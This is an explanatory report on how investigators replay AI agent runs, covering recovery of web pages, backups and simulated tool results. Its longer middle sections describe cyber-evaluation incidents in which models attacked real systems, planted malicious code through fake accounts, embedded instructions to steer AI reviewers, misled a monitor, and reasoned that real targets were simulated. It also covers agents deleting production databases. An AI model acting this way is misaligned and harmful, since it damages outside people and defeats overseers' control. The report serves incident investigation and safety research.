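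Web searches are harder to recover. OpenAI's record of a search has fields for the queries, the addresses of pages the agent opened and any phrase it looked for on a page, but not for the page's text. Customers can request additional data, and one of the options is for web search results, but OpenAI doesn't describe it. OpenAI's *Input Items* offers the same options to customers who list the items behind a stored response. An operator who didn't request the data during the run may be able to get some of it later, if the response is still in storage.

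The operator's own software usually takes the screenshots, so it can save copies. A saved copy may still differ from the image the model received, because OpenAI's system may compress images under its default setting.

### Finding an old version of a web page

If the log has only a page's address, the investigator has to find out what the page contained at the time, and the page may no longer exist. Pew Research Center (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, checked a sample of nearly a million pages collected between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 25% of them were no longer accessible, including 38% of the pages from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. The 8% is the most relevant figure for an investigation that starts within a few months. Changed pages are harder to notice than missing ones because they produce no error and can look like the original.

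The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages, may have an old version of a page. It has preserved more than one trillion pages since 1996, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2011), in *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, found that between 35% and 90% of addresses had at least one archived copy, depending on the source of the addresses. Those figures are old, and they overstate how many pages can be restored for a replay, which needs a copy saved close to the time of the run.

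The Internet Archive's coverage of news is getting worse because publishers are trying to stop AI companies from taking their articles through it. More than 240 news organisations in nine countries, including CNN and the New York Times, are limiting what the archive's crawlers (the programs that collect pages) can save, according to The Next Web. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that 23 major news sites block one of these crawlers, as does Reddit. By mid-2026, the number of local outlets blocking the archive had reached 340, according to *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. These counts cover different groups and kinds of restriction, so they can't be added together.

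Some restricted pages may still exist in the archive. WIRED reports that the Guardian lets the archive's crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's interface. An investigator who can't find a page there could ask the publisher for the version that was live on the day of the run, since many publishers keep their own edit histories.

The archive is also limiting bulk downloads in response to publishers' concerns. These limits matter little to someone looking for one page, but they could make it harder to replay the run of a research agent that opened hundreds.

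Even a complete web archive wouldn't restore a search, because it saves pages and not the list of results that a search engine returned for a particular query. If the log names ten results and the investigator can recover only seven, the replay tests an agent that got seven results. *Bridge Evidence* deletes search results one at a time and treats each deletion as an experiment. Here the investigator has in effect deleted three at once, without choosing which. News articles are especially likely to be missing, so the replayed agent may rely more on company websites and blogs than the original did.

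### Pages that differ between visitors

Some pages have no single version to recover because their content varies by location, account or time. A shop can show different prices in different countries, a news site can show subscribers more text, and a travel site can change its offers every minute. The archive's crawler visits from its own location without the agent's account, so its copy may differ from the agent's page even if both loaded at the same moment.

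An archived page may also combine material from different dates. A modern page consists of a main file plus images, scripts and data that the browser loads separately. The crawler may save these parts at different times, and the archive puts together the copies closest in date. The page could then show a price from March beside a stock level from May, a combination that no visitor ever saw. *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2015) found this problem to be widespread. An agent that reads only the main file's text is less exposed to this problem than one that looks at screenshots.

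An investigator can check an archived copy of a page against the rest of the log. If the agent told its user that a flight cost $412 and the archived copy shows $389, the copy probably differs from the page the agent saw, although the agent could have misread the price. If several figures and an unusual phrase all match, the investigator can be more confident about those parts of the page. The rest of the page may still differ, and a sentence the agent never quoted may have influenced it.

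### Saved traffic, snapshots and version histories

An operator can avoid many of these problems by recording the agent's network traffic during the run. The recording contains what each website sent to the agent, including the prices and account pages it saw. It doesn't contain pages the agent didn't request, and even a repeated request can fail to match the recorded one if it includes the time or a one-time code. Recordings also contain passwords and personal data unless the operator removes them. If the agent uses a hosted search tool, the pages go to the provider's servers, so the operator can't record that traffic.

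The operator can preserve files and programs on the agent's own machine by saving a snapshot of the disk or of the container (an isolated package holding a program and the files it needs). The replayed agent can then open files the original agent never opened. A disk snapshot doesn't include running programs or the contents of memory, and no snapshot of the machine includes the websites and company systems the machine connects to.

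File version histories can replace a missing snapshot. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes how Claude deleted the law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of lecture notes during a page-numbering task in November 2026. Baude recovered the files because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. To replay that run, an investigator would need the version of every file from just before the task, because the newest surviving copy might already include some of Claude's edits.

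Databases often have point-in-time recovery, which can rebuild the data as it stood at a chosen moment. The system keeps a full backup and a log of later changes. To recover the data, it restores the backup and applies the logged changes in order up to that moment. The log isn't enough if the full backup is gone.

How far back an investigator can go depends on how long the host keeps its backups. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, keeps scheduled daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If a customer complains 40 days after a run and only these backups exist, the investigator has to use a monthly one. That backup could be up to a month older than the run, so it might not include recent orders or the disputed payment.

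The investigator needs to restore the state at the branch point, which may be hours before the damage. If the agent had already changed 30 records by then, the restored state should include those changes but no later ones. If there is no backup from that moment, the investigator can restore an earlier one and repeat the agent's recorded actions up to the branch point, as Canale and Soulis do in their simulated shop. In a real company, other people and programs change the same database, so the investigator has to repeat their actions too.

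| Method | What it can restore | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Web archive | Public pages near the date of the run | Private pages, search rankings, many news articles |
| Saved network traffic | The pages and data the agent received | Anything it didn't request, and hosted tools |
| Disk or container snapshot | Files and programs on the agent's machine | Outside services, and usually memory |
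| File version history | Earlier versions of individual files | Files outside the service, and versions it has deleted |
| Point-in-time recovery | A database at a chosen moment | Other systems, and moments outside the retention period |

Combining these methods creates another problem, because the copies may come from different times. If the database is from 2 pm and the files are from the night before, an order in the database may refer to a document that didn't exist when the files were copied. An agent that stops to investigate the mismatch is responding to something the original agent never encountered.

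### Frozen websites in agent benchmarks

People who test web agents have the same problem, because a task written for a live site can become impossible when the site changes. Their solutions show how much can be done with different kinds of copies of a site.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 tasks from 137 real websites, with saved copies of the pages. At each step the agent sees a saved page and chooses what to click or type. Researchers can study the agent's next action by comparing that choice with the one a person made, but if the agent clicks something else, there is no saved page to show what would have happened.

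*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives agents working websites that run on the researchers' own computers. Its 812 tasks involve an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a system for managing web content. The agent can follow any link or submit a form, and the researchers can restore the original state before the next test. An investigator would need this kind of copy to follow a changed run to its end. Usually only the site's owner has the software and data to make one, so saved pages are much easier to get.

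### Simulated tool results

When nothing can be restored, the investigator can have another model simulate the tool's responses. The simulator receives the agent's call, the record of the run so far and whatever the investigator knows about the environment. It can answer any query, so the replay never has to stop, but some of its answers will be guesses. If the replayed agent opens a customer's refund history and no copy exists, the simulator has to make one up. A history with no refunds and one with twelve would both look realistic, but they could lead the agent to opposite decisions.

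Simulators make mistakes even when they have all the facts. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. For each call, the simulator received the tool's source code and all the environment's data as it stood before the call. It had to predict the tool's response and every change to the data, and the researchers compared both predictions with the results of running the code. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning turned off.

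| Changes the call made to the data | Response exactly right | Resulting data exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66–84% | 99–100% |
| 1 or 2 | 10–96% | 22–50% |
| 3 to 6 | 12.5–81.5% | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 8–74% | 4–28% |

Across all calls that changed something, the best model got the resulting data exactly right only 23% of the time, and the worst 10%. When there were five changes to predict, no model was right more than 4% of the time, and many predicted no changes at all for the larger updates. Results were slightly better for some of the largest updates because those often repeated one simple change many times.

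Some of the failures would hardly matter in a replay. Claude and MiniMax, which often left out the structure around a message, had the lowest response scores. An exact match also fails if one timestamp is wrong, and a simulator can't reliably reproduce timestamps without access to the original clock. More seriously, the models often omitted side effects, such as an update to a related record.

The most troublesome errors for an investigator are those the agent can't notice. In four of the models, when a call made at least three changes and the model got the data wrong, the response was still exactly right in 50% to 64% of cases. For example, a simulated payment tool might correctly report "refund issued" but not update the order. If the agent checks the order again, it may find no refund and pay a second time. The investigator would see the agent pay twice, although the simulator's error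 caused the second payment.

Liu and colleagues could give their simulator the complete data and the source code, but most investigators lack one or both. Investigators also use the simulator over many steps, so an early error can affect later results. But models that reason before answering may do better than the test suggests, and a replay that only reads data avoids the worst errors.

One improvement is to have a program keep track of the data, so that the model doesn't have to remember every change. *MCP-Persona* (2026) does this with coded imitations of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app. It compares them with 50 recorded interactions with the real tools, half successful and half failed. On two measures of text similarity, the coded tools' responses scored about three times as high as a simpler simulator's. The simpler simulator tended to return generic errors where Lark's server gave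 specific codes. This difference may affect what an agent does next, because it might try another way to get access after reading "permission denied" but just retry after reading "something went wrong".

To make the comparison fair, the researchers first had to work out from each recording what data must have existed beforehand. An investigator can do this too, but a recording shows only part of the original environment. If the agent opened a file called "refund-policy", the recording shows that the file existed and includes its text, but it doesn't show the contents of a neighbouring file the agent never opened.

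An investigator can test a simulator before using it by having it predict tool results that are already in the log. The investigator should withhold those results from the simulator. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) scores such predictions on whether the action takes effect and how well the objects it reveals match the real ones. The paper also tests a prompt that makes the model determine whether an action is possible before describing its result. A simulator that scores well on familiar calls may still give poor answers to new ones.

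A simulated result can be accurate and still look artificial. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a model to judge whether a coding agent's tool results are real. If a replayed agent concludes that its own results are simulated, it may change its behaviour.

### What came back after an agent deleted a database

The data an owner most wants back may be of little use in a replay. In February 2026, for example, alexeyondata lost the database behind DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, while using Claude Code to move a different website. The database contained two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

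The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it manages, but the file was on the developer's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began creating duplicates. The developer stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent worked on this, the developer copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the production systems. It then decided that "terraform destroy" would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates individually. The command removed the production database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic backups.

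Amazon's cloud service, AWS, found a backup that wasn't visible to the developer and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Meanwhile, the developer rebuilt the other infrastructure and merged several load balancers, which distribute traffic between servers, into one.

| State | What happened to it | Value in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Course database | AWS restored it from a hidden backup | Low, unless the agent had read the data |
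| Network, servers and load balancers | The developer rebuilt them with changes | A new listing would differ from the original |
| Duplicate infrastructure | The agent deleted it | High, but only the logged command output could show it |
| Older state file | It came from an archive on the old computer | High, because it listed what the command would delete |
| State file in use before that | The older file replaced it | High, because it listed the duplicates |

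An investigator could test whether the agent would have stopped if it had known what the older state file contained. They would branch the run just before the destroy command and add a tool result listing the production database and servers, taken from the archived file. In the comparison runs, the added result would list only the duplicates, so that both groups include a check of the state file. The investigator only has to count how often the model requests the destroy command, so the test needs neither the restored database nor a working cloud account.

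A restored database can also differ from the original. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 reset the database of a developer's personal website, as SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I'm to blame") describes. The agent had given a database tool called Prisma the live database's address in place of a disposable one's. Prisma cleared all 22 tables and started rebuilding them from outdated instructions. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, weren't in those instructions and disappeared completely. AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Rebuilt content may be good enough for a website's visitors, but a replay that queries it could get different answers from those in the original run.

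The amount that can be restored may also change during an investigation. In another case, an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. At first PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup that lacked recent records, according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps disaster backups at another location and eventually recovered all the data. An investigator who accepted the first backup would have replayed the run with three months of records missing.

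Railway has since changed the tool as well. The command the agent used had deleted data immediately, but it now schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and lets the customer undo it. Even with the original data restored, an agent connected to today's service could discover its mistake and cancel the deletion, which the original agent could not do.

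## What happened when real incidents were replayed with nearly full records?

In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) replayed runs in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attacked real people and systems. They had the model's raw reasoning, the exact prompts and every logged tool result, but they couldn't safely reconnect the model to the live internet. Instead, another model made up the results of any new tool calls. Because so little else was missing, these replays are the best-documented tests so far of what a replay can establish.

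### The incidents

Both organisations were measuring how well models carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safeguards switched off. The models worked on capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of data.

In Anthropic's exercises, the agent was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found four incidents with this cause. In the most serious, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system. In a third, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The fourth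 involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic found it too late to study it in the same depth.

UK AISI ran one challenge 122 times across several models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

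In both cases, Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described its real targets as simulated. If that belief caused the attacks, clear evidence that the targets were real should have stopped them, and a counterfactual replay can test this.

### Evidence, plain statements and instructions

Anthropic cut off the Mythos 5 transcript at a chosen action, edited the text just before it and let the model continue. A language model then graded whether Mythos 5 still took the harmful action. When a continuation lasted more than one turn, a Claude model simulated the tool results.

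The researchers branched the run at action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. At each point, they added details that made the environment look more real or more simulated, such as genuine or fake security certificates, and then resampled five turns.

At action 67, editing the evidence of realism raised the share of resamples in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its behaviour didn't change significantly. It took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of resamples, whether the evidence was edited to suggest the real internet, edited to suggest a simulation, or left unchanged. At action 58, the rate was between 74% and 89% in all three conditions.

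However, a model can say that a target might be real without believing that it is. In one resample the model wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". The researchers therefore tried a blunter edit, adding a line to the tool output to state that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of resamples it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model changed its actions when it was certain about the target, but not when it merely might harm someone.

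Another edit added a user message reminding Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. But the researchers inserted the reminder into a finished transcript, so the three turns after it were apparently the logged ones, which Mythos 5 had written without seeing any reminder. The replayed transcript would then show the model ignoring the instruction three times. In a real run, a model that received the reminder would probably have stopped immediately in most cases and never written those turns. The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence about how often an early warning from an operator would work.

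Opus 4.7 responded to different edits. It had already called its target real in its reasoning, so adding a registration record for a business that had existed for years barely changed its rate of action against the company, which went from about 69% to 67%. A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions only read data. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. This model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, which Anthropic could confirm only by changing the evidence of realism and the information about permission separately.

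### Stated beliefs before and after compaction

In some of Anthropic's experiments, the researchers stopped the logged transcript at many points, asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems and recorded its answers. These experiments didn't need simulated tool results.

| Point in the Mythos 5 run | Answers acknowledging real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after committing to publish the package, around action 70 | About 88% at the peak |
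| Around action 250 | About 15% |
| After the first compaction, around action 870 | Near zero |
| While publishing the package, around action 1,400 | Near zero |
| After the second compaction, around action 1,690 | About 40%, settling near 30% |

The jump after the second compaction is more likely due to changes in which evidence remained in the context, and how the shorter record described it, than to the model reconsidering its view. An investigator who asked only at action 1,600 would conclude that the model saw no danger, even though asking at action 1,700 would often produce an admission.

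Mythos 5's answers also varied with the wording of the question. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary questions and 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it backed away from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%.

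To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, the researchers showed each logged tool result, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. It had treated the results as part of the simulation for 72% and hadn't addressed the question for the rest. The 79% and 1% figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the first comes from a direct question and the second from remarks the model happened to make, but the gap is too large for a lack of ability to plausibly explain it.

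### A decision to stop that rarely came back

At the end of its log, the unreleased research model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking. When Anthropic resampled from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of continuations.

The log was nearly complete, but replays reproduced the logged decision only about once in 18 attempts, so the original run may have been unusual.

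Anthropic points out that a low stopping rate doesn't establish that the model would have gone on indefinitely. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending in a stop, the chance of at least one stop within 200 actions would be 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68%. If a model that continues once nearly always continues again, the chance would stay much closer to 5.5%. The replays covered only ten actions, so they can't show which is the case.

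Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one reduced the stopping rate to zero, so the real name contributed to the decision. The researchers also wrote the start of the model's next reasoning themselves. The model always stopped when this text said the situation was real, and never when it said the situation was a simulation. A neutral text raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so inserting any text may have had an effect, and 14% is the fairer baseline for the other two texts. The assertions had a strong effect, whereas in the blackmail experiments of Macar and colleagues, sentences the model hadn't written barely changed its final decision. Outright statements about the facts may be harder for a model to disregard than passing doubts or ethical concerns.

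Changing the instructions had a large effect too. When the researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task in every resample within four turns of finding its original target offline. In the logged run, it had searched for other targets instead.

### Why Anthropic revised its July account

Anthropic first described three of the incidents on July 30, calling them closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. It said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) described the package upload the same way. A few days later, AISI was more cautious about its own incident. Its researchers weren't yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios'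 *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to the security failure and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

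If the July account were right, Mythos 5 would attack less often as evidence that the situation was real grew. The resampling at action 67 contradicts this, at least for evidence that left some doubt. It doesn't show that the model knew the truth and lied. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and found only weak hints of unspoken doubt when it used tools to read the model's internal activity. The September account therefore says that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

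The same reasoning also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning.

### How AISI edited the compaction summary

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and tightened internet access before resuming them, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI ran its replays in a simulator without internet access.

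In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They summarised it using the compaction process from the original evaluation, then edited the summary. Mythos 5 worked from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with simulated tool results based on the original transcripts where possible.

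This approach leaves out the model's earlier reasoning, even though the investigators had it. The summary is then the only information the model has about the matter, so once a fact is deleted from it, no earlier reasoning can still reflect that fact. However, the replay starts from a shorter context than the agent had at that step.

The investigators also changed the baseline. The first version of the summary called the targeted people "personas" and used the word "sim". The investigators replaced this wording with neutral terms in every experiment, including the one with no further edits. Mythos 5 still attacks without the misleading words, but the results don't measure how much those words contributed to the original attack.

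The investigators then added up to 16 clarifications. In some, they stated that the maintainer's account had existed long before the exercise, that it fell outside the authorised targets or that an attack would affect real people. In others, they removed details Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from none to 16, and ran 25 continuations per model for each number.

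With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, where "continuing" includes preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action. When the investigators asked the model directly, it needed about four clarifications on average to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Further clarifications changed its answers but not its behaviour.

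The researchers next added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the model's summary. It stated that the people were real, forbade any attack and told the model to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (Wilson interval about 4% to 30%, compared with 87% to 100% without the section). The section therefore prevented most attacks, but far from reliably. AISI notes that operators usually put such rules in a system prompt or user message, which a model might follow more closely than its own summary.

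The section may have worked partly because it comes at the end of the printed summary, whereas the clarifications are scattered through several pages of notes that still list the next steps of the attack. Anthropic's reminder experiment suggests that recent text has more effect. Position could also help explain why one plain statement of fact stopped Mythos 5's original upload in Anthropic's replay, while 16 clarifications had no visible effect in AISI's. But the tests differed in other ways too. Anthropic counted one route over five turns, while AISI counted any continued attack over as many as 50 turns.

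### The gap between answers and actions

The contrast between what Mythos 5 said and what it did comes from two branches of the same replay. The investigators asked about the maintainer in one branch and let the model resume its task in the other. This prevented the question from influencing the attack, but it also means that the copy that gave the right answer wasn't the one that attacked.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 didn't attack. The result depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues instead asked whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between what the models said and what they did only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

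The investigators also collected the models' reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and judged 15 types to be clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. Every invalid reason the investigators saw supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. This is good evidence of bias, because ordinary mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion.

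As the attack went on, Mythos 5 increasingly said, when asked, that the maintainer was simulated. The new tool results don't seem to justify the change. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 25 runs and judged that the new results were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of them, and evidence for a link in only one. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of simulated tool results in only 9% of these trajectories.

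With full access to the reasoning, AISI also found a problem with provider summaries. In replays with summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue. The investigators believe the summarising model wrote these refusals. Similar text appeared in the original incident, so someone with only the summaries might have thought that Mythos 5 had considered stopping.

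### Models that noticed the simulation

A model in a replay may correctly suspect that its surroundings are simulated. This simulation awareness could make it more willing to attack, because it may reason that nobody can get hurt. AISI left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the main incident analysis and reported its figures only in an appendix, because its simulation awareness was too high for the investigators to trust the results.

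They did include it in a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, each of which gave a model a legitimate target and an opportunity to attack somebody else. The investigators distinguished two kinds of suspicion. A model might suspect that a service such as a code-hosting site is a copy built for the exercise, or that its tool results are fabricated and no program ran. The first suspicion is reasonable in a capture-the-flag task.

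| Model | Stated that tool results were fabricated | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Under 10% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Under 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Under 10% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Under 10% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Under 10% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Under 10% | 0% |

Mythos 5 attacked most often but rarely called its tool results fabricated, so suspicion of fabrication can't explain most of its attacks. The 32% for GPT-6 Astra is much harder to interpret because only about 33 of its 300 runs lack such a statement, and in some of those the model might have had the same suspicion without writing it down. AISI points out that the attacks went outside the model's instructions, even in a simulation.

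A model's statement that it is in a simulation is not good evidence that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models showed this belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

A model may instead suspect that someone is testing its alignment, and behave better because of it. This can make a simulator's attack rates too low, the opposite of the error that can occur when a model recognises the simulation. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs in the larger evaluation, and newer Claude models did so much more often.

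### Anthropic's own assessment of the AISI incident

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) both came out on October 23. The two organisations had shared findings, but AISI's report describes the analyses as independent. AISI concentrated on replaying one transcript with many different edits. Anthropic examined that transcript in depth, along with the other eight in which Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions.

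The wider reading found misconduct beyond the worst run. In five of the other eight runs, Mythos 5 expected an AI to review its code and tried to embed instructions to steer the reviewer, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In the main run, after a reviewer objected to the code, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the malicious part again.

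Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had judged the earlier incidents less harshly in September, when it said that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. Anthropic rated the two Mythos 5 cases as about equally serious. The misleading messages are in the log, so the judgement of dishonesty doesn't depend on a replay. It is harder to establish whether Mythos 5 also misrepresented its own beliefs about the maintainer.

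Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models attacked much less. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested.

Anthropic's September work offers some support for the training explanation. The researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and gave it extra exercises in respecting limits. It then averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Both versions came from the same copy, so this comparison is better controlled than one between different products. But the scores came from simulated scenarios, so the extra exercises could also have made the model better at recognising tests.

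Putting a newer model into only one old transcript can also give a misleading picture of its behavior. When Opus 5 was asked to take the next turn at action 67 of the Mythos 5 run, it declined to proceed in 100% of resamples, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5 itself. At a decision point in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 declined in close to 0%.

### Which results depend on the simulator

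Anthropic and AISI acknowledge that their simulated environments differ from the real ones. A simulator affects a result only after the replayed model makes a new tool call and reads the simulated output, so the risk that it distorted a result depends on how the investigators measured that result.

| Result | Dependence on simulated tool results |
|---|---|
| Copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of logged tool results to be real | None |
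| Mythos 5's stated beliefs shifted during the run and after compactions | None |
| Mythos 5 said that an attack would harm a real person | None at the start of the replay |
| A scope reminder worked best as the last message | Little, since stopping at once needs no new results |
| Evidence of realism didn't change Mythos 5's actions | Some, over five turns |
| The research model rarely stopped again | Some, over up to ten actions |
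| Mythos 5 kept attacking despite 16 clarifications | Substantial, over up to 50 turns |
| Newer models attacked less in complete simulated scenarios | Very high |

The result with 16 clarifications is more robust than its place in the table suggests. A faulty simulator could have changed how far an attack went, but to undermine the result, it would also have to be the reason Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs when the summary described the targets as real and out of scope. The exact rate on the live internet could still be different.

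Complete simulations are more likely to seem fake to the model because the simulator produces every tool result. Anthropic rebuilt the situation from scratch and ran it 150 times, with another model controlling the environment and trying to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model treated at least part of its surroundings as fake. The surroundings were fake, so these runs can't show whether the model correctly recognised this or was biased towards assuming it. Anthropic warns against treating the percentages as rates of harmful action in real use.

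AISI had the same difficulty when it asked models to investigate whether the maintainer was real before answering. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while other models often concluded he or she was real. But the investigation took place in a simulation, so AISI says it is unclear what a reasonable investigator in the model's position should have concluded.

Other limitations would remain even with a perfect simulator. Both groups used language models to grade most of the results. In AISI's work, Claude Opus 5 ran the simulations, graded the responses and was one of the models tested. Anthropic trusts comparisons between edited and unedited runs more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both kinds of run. AISI warns that its findings come only from cybersecurity exercises and that it lacks the training data needed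 to confirm why Mythos 5 reasons as it does.

Anthropic also says that, in practice, it trusts the models' reasoning and answers more than its resampling results, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That preference is odd, because the July account went wrong by relying on the models' own words. Resampling has its own errors, but it showed that Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible real target in 88% of runs and went ahead about as often as before.

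## Which gaps invalidate a replay, and how can an investigator tell?

Anthropic and UK AISI had to substitute little more than the results of new tool calls. Most investigators are missing more, and the same gap can invalidate one conclusion but not another. In a hypothetical case, a clinic's scheduling agent cancels a patient's appointment and says the referral letter had expired. The patient wants to know whether that was the real reason. The investigator has the messages and the tool results, including the letter's date, but not the clinic's system prompt or the model's reasoning.

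### Four questions about each missing piece

For each missing piece, the investigator should ask:

1. Was it in the model's context before the branch point?
2. Could it have caused the action by itself?
3. Could it change the effect of the element that the replay tests?
4. Can the investigator resupply it exactly?

Material that wasn't in the agent's context can't have influenced its next action. The replay should therefore not include web pages the agent never opened or reasoning the server had already discarded.

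One part of the context may have been enough to produce the action. If the clinic had instructed the agent in its prompt to cancel any appointment the patient hadn't confirmed, and this patient hadn't confirmed, the agent would probably have cancelled the appointment regardless of the date on the letter.

Other pieces can't cause the action but can still distort the test. An instruction to accept letters for a month after they expire would never make an agent cancel an appointment. It would make the expiry date matter much less, so a replay without it would exaggerate the date's effect. If u is the missing piece, û the investigator's substitute (which may be nothing at all) and Δ(u) the counterfactual effect with u in the context, then

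error = Δ(û) − Δ(u)

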